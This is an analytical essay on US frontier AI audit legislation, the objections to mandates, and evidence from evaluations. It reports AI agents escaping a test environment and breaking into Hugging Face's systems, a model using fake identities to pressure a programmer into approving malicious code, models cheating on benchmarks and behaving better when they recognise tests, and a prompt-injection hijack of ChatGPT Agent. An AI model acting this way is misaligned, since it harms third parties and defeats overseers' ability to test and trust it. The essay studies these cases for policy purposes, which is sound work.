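Under the bill, a developer in any tier must report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. An IVO must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decides that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order, but can also issue one without an alert, and against a developer in any tier.

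An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release. It normally goes through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent for that.
2. A provisional order takes effect and lasts for up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the government has to show adequate evidence. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
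4. The Secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts for 90 days, and renewing it requires new findings.

Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to ten years in prison.

This is an emergency veto. A Secretary who disliked a company could misuse it, because courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows. The company could lose 45 days of sales before the order lapsed, without ever getting a ruling on whether it was justified. The Secretary could not then issue a second order on the same facts, which limits the damage.

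The bill does more to prevent officials from bypassing the process. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Anthropic's October draft had a similar clause, but the FRONTIER Act had one three months earlier. Such a clause would have prevented the government from using export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 if it had cited that kind of risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as an ordinary security flaw, might still have been able to act.

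### The revised bill and state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases. Supporters wanted one national standard. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, contrasted the bill's "clear, uniform" standards with a different set of rules in each of the fifty states.

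The bill set no later date for overriding state laws, so the override would have taken effect when the president signed it, before the federal duties began. If the president had signed in January 2027, the first compliance audits might not have begun until January 2028. The Under Secretary would have had until July 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would have had another year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The first IVO report could easily have taken until January 2029. During those two years, Illinois could not have enforced its own audits. AVERI asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

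In September, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan's revised bill, before Congress by early December, moves toward this. Hashim and colleagues report that it does not override stronger state laws, a change they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The bill still relies on IVOs and a new regulator in the Commerce Department, lets the government block dangerous models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

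The Illinois audit could survive under the revised bill. The largest companies might then face a state audit, a federal compliance audit and an IVO's assessments in the same year. Much of the work would overlap, and regulators could avoid much of the duplication by accepting one another's reports. The change may also have lost the bill its Republican support, since a national standard was one of the July bill's main attractions for people who would otherwise prefer fewer rules. Trahan has said that talks with Obernolte continue, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

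Some companies may have auditors before Congress votes. On 3 December, the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The agreement is nonbinding, so missing the deadline would not break the law.

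### Whether such audits are only paperwork

People who want approval before release object that a company could read an alarming audit and launch anyway. Opponents of mandates can also object that if an audit cannot stop a dangerous product, companies are paying for reports that protect nobody.

The objection is strong against a law that requires only an audit and its publication, but weaker against the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". The bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. Suppose the start-up promises in its framework not to release a model until the biology tests are complete, and an auditor finds that it released one halfway through. The Attorney General could use the audit as evidence to seek a fine of up to $1 million a day and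 a court order enforcing the framework, so the company's own promise would work as a limited veto.

This gives a company a reason to promise less. The bill tries to prevent this with federal minimum requirements for every framework and, for the largest developers, the IVO's judgement of whether the framework is adequate. But the IVO's recommendations have less force than the company's promises. The bill would fine a company for failing to respond to them, but leaves the question of when the company must carry them out to later regulations. If those regulations are weak, an established company could respond to every report and change little.

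At $1 million a day, the fine for a single violation that lasted all year would be up to $365 million. That is under 2% of the yearly revenue of the established company in the table, and nearly three times the start-up's. The companies most able to cause a catastrophe could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, unless the government found several violations at once or a court ordered them to stop.

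An audit can also change what a company does even if the auditor cannot order changes, as voluntary government testing already has. A hospital or an insurer could refuse a product on the basis of a published report, and the company's own safety staff could show the report to the board. These pressures work best on problems that the company can still correct, such as poor security or routinely cutting tests short.

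Regular audits do not help much if a company is about to release the weights of a dangerous model. By the time the next six-monthly report came out, thousands of people could have copies. The emergency order could prevent this, since it also covers models still in development, but only if the IVO was examining the model and recognised the danger before the release. A law without a veto therefore needs an auditor with continuous access to unreleased models, at least at companies that publish their weights. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs that access at the very large developers. A smaller developer that released its weights would face only a yearly check on whether it had kept its own promises, or no audit at all.

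## The case that mandates would restrict useful deployment

In May 2026 the White House considered requiring government approval before companies could release new AI models. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that companies might have to prove some future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Encode, an AI policy group, reported that free-market think tanks, industry-aligned advisers and some academics opposed the idea.

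The administration had previously agreed with them. Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that federal officials also opposed state rules on frontier AI because they feared the rules would discourage development.

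Most of the opponents quoted here argued against approval before release. Some of their objections, such as the cost of compliance, also apply to regular audits, but others, such as the harm from delaying a release, mostly don't.

### An academic statement of the doubts

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether the technical methods exist for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules, and whether the government could administer them. They doubt that it could run a large licensing or auditing programme itself, partly because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs work in government.

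According to the article, a rule can fail by not reducing the harm that prompted it or by serving one goal at the expense of another. For example, a privacy audit might push a company to delete the personal data that a bias auditor would need.

Guha and colleagues' main example of the first failure is biological weapons. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had pointed students with no scientific training towards possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers. They suggest that inspecting the laboratories that could make a pathogen might do more good than restricting chatbots. Their comparison used the chatbots of the time, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the point about laboratories still holds, since a would-be attacker needs materials and equipment as well as advice.

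The article supports the case against licensing more than the case against audits. It recommends incident reporting and independent audits, with a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervising the auditors.

### What users lose while they wait

A delay deprives users of the new model's advantage over what they already have, for as long as the delay lasts. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot that saves each of them two hours a week, and a new version would save two and a half. Over six weeks, the new version would save each person 15 hours, while the old one, which they still have, saves 12. A six-week delay would therefore lose each person three hours, or 30 million hours in total.

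At $25 an hour, that is still a loss of $750 million. A review certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster would justify the delay only if the chance of that disaster was above 7.5 in 10,000. If the review caught only half of such dangers, the chance would have to be above 15 in 10,000. The loss also recurs. If four such improvements a year each arrive six weeks late, every user loses 12 hours a year.

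Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, would probably say that this sum leaves out the most important benefits. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he argues that no regulator 30 years ago foresaw online shopping or the many small businesses that now depend on the internet. Stricter safety rules could have prevented uses that nobody knew to protect. This argument is stronger against rules that stop products altogether than against a six-week wait, which would only delay the discovery of new uses.

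Supporters of a mandate can reply that users may be able to switch to a rival's new model in the meantime, and that regular audits need not delay releases. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how much better each new model is than the best available alternative at work people actually do. They would also need to know how long reviews take and how many products companies abandon because of them. Evidence on delays in China and the European Union bears on the last two questions.

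### Fixed costs and small firms

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects established companies to absorb the costs of approval more easily than start-ups. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) notes that economists were not very surprised when OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons accepts that Altman's safety concerns are genuine but thinks licensing would reduce the number of competitors and make their products more alike.

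Guha and colleagues describe how Pymetrics, which sold AI hiring software and had already built its own audit tool, worked with a political strategy firm to promote New York City's law requiring bias audits of such software. The campaign secured seven co-sponsors. A company that helps to write a requirement it can already meet gains an advantage over competitors that cannot.

Audits also take money and staff time. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list reviewers' fees, interviews with employees, and the hours that managers and lawyers spend on the review's terms and on confidential documents. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so even a narrow review may be too expensive for a small company. Homewood and colleagues suggest reducing costs with an internal review beforehand, a single contact person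 and a narrower scope.

Few cost figures have been published, and no developer seems to have published the price of a frontier audit. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%, but those estimates cover compliance in general. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs a company over $300,000 a year to have one engineer take part in setting technical standards. If an audit needed ten specialists for a year at that rate, it would cost $3 million.

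The table compares both amounts with the cost of training a model, treating euros and dollars as equal. The small firm is hypothetical. The other training costs come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which quotes Dario Amodei's 2024 forecasts for the two later generations.

| Model | Training cost | $400,000 of compliance work | $3 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|
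| Small firm's model | $2 million | 20% | 150% |
| GPT-4 | $41 million | about 1% | about 7% |
| Frontier model, forecast for 2024 | about $1 billion | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Following generation | about $10 billion | 0.004% | 0.03% |

The objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that covers every developer than against one that covers only the largest. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But exempting small firms also exempts any dangerous models they build, which was one of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

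Complying with several sets of rules can multiply the cost. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that American developers risked being caught between European regulation and state mandates. *Adam Thierer Testimony* calls these pressures the "Brussels Effect" and the "Sacramento Effect". *AI Audits*, a memo on European rules and state bills, acknowledges the problem but argues that a developer could reuse one dossier of evidence everywhere, with short additions for each state.

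Invoices and staff hours from the first companies that Illinois audits would be better evidence than any of these estimates. It would also help to know whether start-ups stay just below the legal thresholds to avoid an audit.

### Putting immature tests into law

A legislature could require a test that researchers later find useless. Developers would still have to pass it, and might design their models around it.

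Lyons doubts that anyone can write a good enough test. Drawing on work by Bronwyn Howell, a colleague at the institute, Lyons says a drug has fixed chemical properties and risks that scientists can measure, whereas a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developers cannot predict all its mistakes. On this view, a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security".

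This argument also weakens Lyons's alternative, which relies on developers to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. If an outside examiner can learn very little from tests, the developer can learn little from them too. A company knows its own model better, but that is a reason to give examiners more access.

Guha and colleagues make the narrower argument that standards can take too long to develop. American researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published standards in 1986 and 1993. The government did not collect all ten fingerprints at every visa office and American airport until 2008. AI developers release new models every few months, so a standard that took even three years to agree on could describe systems no longer in use. The regulator would also have to decide which updates were large enough to need a new licence. If every update needed one,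 a company might put off fixing a security flaw.

New York City's hiring law shows what can happen when a government requires audits before setting a standard for them. Enforcement was due to start in January 2023, but the city postponed it twice after many companies and others asked what an audit had to contain. The final rule required auditors to compare how often the software favoured people of different sexes and races. That made the duty clearer, but Guha and colleagues warn that requiring a single measure of fairness can leave other kinds of bias undetected or even make them worse.

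Experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) suggest that a single rule about auditors' access could also be wrong for some audits. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, its access to a model's internals and the number of queries it could make. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer, access to the model's inner layers was decisive. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had built, so the exact amounts may not carry over to a frontier system.

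A legislature can avoid much of this problem by requiring an independent examination without prescribing the test, as the FRONTIER Act does, although officials would still have to approve the examiners' methods. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how quickly good tests go out of date and whether regulators replace them in time. A yearly record of the tests a regulator used and the dangers they missed would help answer both questions.

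### Officials who fear blame

An official reviewing a model that is probably safe has a personal reason to delay it longer than the public would want. If the official clears the model and someone uses it to attack a hospital, there will be hearings and newspaper stories. Three more months of tests would probably draw less attention, because the people who would have benefited from the model may never know what they missed. The pressure to delay is greater for this kind of harm, because people tend to demand regulation of what psychologists call "dread risk", which Guha and colleagues describe as risk that seems uncontrollable and catastrophic.

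Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute in Florida, similarly argues that such powers grow. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel fears that an American review could expand in the same way, starting with guardrails against cyberweapons and ending with demands that a company explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy.

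Courts and elections constrain American agencies, so one would have far less freedom to expand its powers than China's government had. The fear of blame is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on bad motives. One remedy is a deadline, as in a proposal described by the Institute for Security and Technology. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time.

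Researchers could find out how cautious regulators with a veto are by following models that one country held back and another allowed. If most of these models did no unusual harm where they were available, opponents of mandates would have good evidence that the first country had been too strict.

### Open-weight developers

Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can no longer watch for misuse or keep the filters in place. If the law required every developer to monitor users and stop dangerous uses, nobody could lawfully release an open-weight model, even if legislators did not intend to ban such models.

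Some users would lose a lot if mandates restricted open-weight models. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can study the model's inner workings. Guha and colleagues add that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws, citing an essay by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. They think licensing could make it harder for outsiders to expose a model's faults.

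A law could instead impose only duties that a developer can carry out before publishing a model. The developer could test the model with its filters removed, since other people will be able to remove them, and publish the results. This would cost a small developer money but would not require control over other people's computers. Supporters of an approval requirement would not be satisfied if the developer could still publish a model that had failed.

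The two sides need evidence on how much harm people do with open-weight models that they could not have done with a closed model or a search engine. They also need to know how often outsiders find serious flaws in open models before criminals exploit them.

### Rivals abroad

If American companies have to wait and foreign ones do not, customers may go to the foreign companies, and so may the money for developing the next generation of models. The Trump administration made a version of this argument when it revoked Biden's order, saying the order could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Guha and colleagues also expect demand for unlicensed models to encourage suppliers overseas, whom American officials would struggle to control.

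Loesel reports that Chinese companies also need clearance before they can offer generative AI to the public at home. This partly answers the argument, but the requirement may not delay what they offer abroad.

A developer is also free to use its new model for research while public release is delayed. The company would lose some revenue, but its engineers could continue to build the next model. The SAFE AI Act would remove much of this freedom because it requires tests before internal use as well.

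How much a review delay matters depends on how far the leading American models are ahead of their foreign rivals. A four-week review would use up little of a nine-month lead but most of a six-week lead. Sales figures would show whether customers switch during a delay or just wait.

### Existing law and liability

Opponents also say the law already punishes most of the harms people fear. Making biological weapons is illegal with or without a chatbot's help, and an employer that discriminates can be sued whether or not it used software. Lyons thinks lawsuits will give companies a reason to be careful and will reveal which abilities and design choices cause injuries. Industry standards could then develop from actual cases.

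Lawsuits have some advantages over tests. They deal with harm that has already happened to a particular person, so nobody has to guess how a model might behave, and a company that does no damage pays little. But victims have to be able to prove their case, and a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

Guha and colleagues explain why a discrimination claim can be hard to prove. Suppose a rejected applicant shows that a hiring program favours men. If the employer gives a legitimate business reason for using it, the applicant has to show that a less discriminatory program would have worked as well. That may be impossible if the vendor keeps the software secret. An audit law could make the employer look for alternatives and record what it found, so liability and audits may work better together than either alone.

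The pending suits against chatbot companies will provide some evidence. If victims win compensation and the companies then change their products, Lyons's approach will look more promising for ordinary harms. The suits will provide much less evidence about epidemics, where nobody would want to wait for a test case.

### What opponents would have instead

Loesel and Londoño both favour voluntary testing by CAISI. Loesel relays a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, so that the government can identify threats and prepare. This would need no new law. The wait could be nearly as long as under a mandatory review, but the company could end it whenever it liked.

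Lyons's main example of successful self-policing is Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic discovered this in its own tests in the spring of 2026, held back the public release, and gave a small group of companies early access so they could strengthen their defences. The episode shows that a company can act responsibly without a mandate, but a less careful company, or one closer to bankruptcy, might behave differently. The ARI coalition told the Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

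Voluntary scrutiny can also be very narrow. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A law could have required better access, though a badly written one might have produced an equally weak inquiry.

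Some opponents of mandates also criticise the government's voluntary measures. After reports in August that the White House would keep its new testing framework secret, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that companies cannot prepare for criteria they have not seen, and that the public cannot tell whether a favourable result means much.

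Thierer would rather regulate harmful uses than the technology itself. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this approach, "permissionless innovation", as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws against specific abuses. For example, a fraud law would apply whether a scammer used a chatbot or a telephone. But someone who thinks models like Mythos already pose a concrete, near-term threat could accept Thierer's principle and still support testing them.

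Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, also proposed that lawmakers temporarily hold off on new AI rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state and local AI laws in the summer of 2025 but dropped it. Some opponents of mandates would accept a federal law if it created a single set of rules. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, says that a national framework could help consumers and industry, provided that it overrides state laws.

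People in all three camps have more reason to support government research on measurement than any other alternative. NIST already publishes voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks, and Londoño presents the work of NIST and CAISI as a way to check companies' safety claims without requiring a licence. With better tests, a regulator would hold back fewer safe products by mistake, and voluntary testing would be more useful if Congress passed no mandate. But CAISI would need money and staff to develop these tests, and its $10 million a year is about 1% of what Amodei expected a single frontier model to cost in 2024.

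## Whether tests can find the dangers

A mandate is justified only if outside examiners find dangers that developers missed, or make developers report dangers they kept to themselves. Examiners have done both in the past two years. But they have also cleared systems that later turned out to have faults, and a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger.

### How testers measure a dangerous ability

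A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause a particular serious harm. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they give it a safer task and use the result to judge the danger. OpenAI's 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability illustrates this process. It also affected the model's launch. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

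Testers describe a threat before they test for it. OpenAI used the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. A model meets that threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A model that needed an expert's hint once an hour might fall short of both conditions and still be very useful to criminals. Testers also don't test for dangers that nobody has thought of, which is how developers missed what AutoGPT could do with a model that only produced text.

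Next, testers choose a proxy task, a safe substitute for the real harm. Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A benchmark usually has fixed targets and an automatic check for success. A real network also has undocumented old machines and staff who notice odd traffic, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still fail in an attack. A model could also do badly on the benchmark but succeed in an attack, if the benchmark demands a skill that real attackers don't need.

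Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by giving it tools, time, good instructions and repeated attempts. Repeated attempts matter because a criminal can make them too. If a model can break into a test system on 5% of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once has a 95% chance of seeing no break-in. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to 8%. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may also score badly on a task it could do. In some of its tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability.

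Test scores can mislead. Once a model gets 100%, the test can't measure any further ability, and a model far better at hacking would get the same score. Anthropic said in its August risk report on an unreleased system called Model 2 that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", Axios reported. A model can also get a high score by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

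The last step is to infer how much real harm the model could do. OpenAI concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. That is close to the first condition for "Critical". The company responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies, monitoring everything it did and adding an alignment test that could block internal use. It then released Astra in September, first to selected organisations and soon after to paying customers.

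This inference depends heavily on judgement, because somebody had to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether the new protections were enough. OpenAI reached an uncomfortable conclusion about its own product, so a developer's own tests can reveal a serious danger. But the company also defined the threshold and decided what to do once the model was near it, and an outside examiner could have challenged either decision.

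### Faults that outsiders found

Government testers have found faults that developers had missed. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) that CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and in about half of their attempts they could take over the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

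The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. The safeguards had improved a great deal, but a tester with only an afternoon would probably have missed the second jailbreak and reported that the newer model was secure.

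Outside testing can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. During a test by the British institute in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code for a public software project. Anthropic disclosed the episode, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. The discovery was useful, but the test had involved an outsider, so a law requiring more testing would also need rules for containing the tests.

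Some of the most useful findings are about the company rather than the model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Other faults go unnoticed until someone checks whether a safeguard is working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen requests. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the gap to a less favourable rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An evaluation of the model's knowledge of biology would not have revealed the gap, but an auditor who asked for the classifier's records might have found it.

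These cases show that outside examiners can find problems, but not how often they do. Examiners and companies have more reason to publish a striking discovery than to report that they found nothing new, and so far companies have mostly chosen which examiners to let in. A mandate might increase the number of discoveries per audit by reaching companies that now avoid scrutiny, or reduce it because many examiners would be less skilled than those at METR or the British institute. A public count of all audits under the Illinois law, including those that found nothing, would help show how often audits find problems.

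### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed published case of outside examination concerns the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, new dangers could appear faster than people can test for them. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic treats "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as the point where this may become a serious concern. The company said publicly in its August risk report that it had not reached that point, though it was less confident than before.

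In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and badly framed questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

For the next examination, METR got much better access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw benchmark results for unreleased models, measures of how training was going, figures on computing power and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.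 Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, as Bot Mutiny reports.

The team also read the private version of the August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

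METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. An examiner with a veto over deployment would have had little reason to use it, even though the public had received too reassuring an account of the pace of AI progress.

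METR also made its own estimate of the pace, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Most of the team judged the overall figure to be about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on more open-ended work may be slower.

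Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the company's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, since the report is about the dangers of going too fast, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

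A law could reduce this problem by giving the government the full report, as the FRONTIER Act would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena the evidence. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

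METR's main contribution in the August case was disclosure. Anthropic already had the figures and admitted in its private report that the speed-up might exceed two. METR, an outsider that could compare the private and published versions, told the public that the published one was too mild. This is good evidence for auditing companies, but weaker evidence for requiring every model to pass a test before release, because such a test would not have involved comparing the two versions.

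It also depended on unusually deep access. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, was closer to what a hurried pre-release check might be. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. If Anthropic had left out an alarming result, METR would have been unlikely to notice. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, its staff acknowledged that their methods would not have worked against a developer trying to manipulate the review.

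Anthropic now says it wants to narrow this gap. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. But deeper access can mean that examiners publish less of what they see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it. By contrast, the team that spent eleven weeks inside had to leave out most of its best evidence.

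### The gap between tests and real use

Even an honest test with full access may not predict what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap".

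Automated tests can make a model look more capable than it is. METR found that code written by AI agents often passed automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to its 2025 progress report. A programmer might reject such code because it lacked documentation or was hard to maintain. If automated tests also overstate how well models perform dangerous tasks, a regulator who relied on the scores would hold back some models that could not do much damage. But a criminal may not care whether malicious code is tidy, so the tests probably overstate ability less for hacking than for ordinary software.

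Testing can miss dangers because users connect models to new tools, far outnumber any team of testers and have much longer to experiment. In June 2026, another company reported a flaw in Fable 5, which had already been through testing.

Tests of behaviour are especially vulnerable because a model may act differently when there are signs that it is being tested. OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The testers gave models very hard hacking problems and planted a honeypot, a tempting shortcut outside the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product. Astra did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI.

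At face value, that is a very large improvement, but Astra may have avoided the shortcut because the set-up looked like a trap. In at least half of the runs, its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of how the honeypot related to the model's training and a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

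The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. An auditor should therefore be less confident that good behaviour in a test will continue after release. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognised all of an auditor's tests, the auditor would report 1%, and running ten times as many would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

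Auditors have some remedies. They can make tests more like real work, read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, and watch what it does after release. METR read GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

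### What a pass and a fail are worth

A tester who sees a model break into a well-protected system knows that the model can do it. If the model fails, the tester knows only that it failed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts used in that test, and someone else may get it to succeed with better tools or instructions.

More test runs help, but less than one might expect. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a product that handles a million tasks a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 incidents daily. The estimate also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use, which is often the weakest assumption.

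Most tests that a regulator could use would give only a noisy score, which is less clear evidence than a successful break-in. How much a failing score means then depends on how common dangerous models are.

Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones while wrongly failing 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
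|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All models | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Of the 61 models that fail, 49 are safe, so a regulator that blocked every failed model would be wrong about 80% of the time. This happens even though the test fails only one safe model in 20, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

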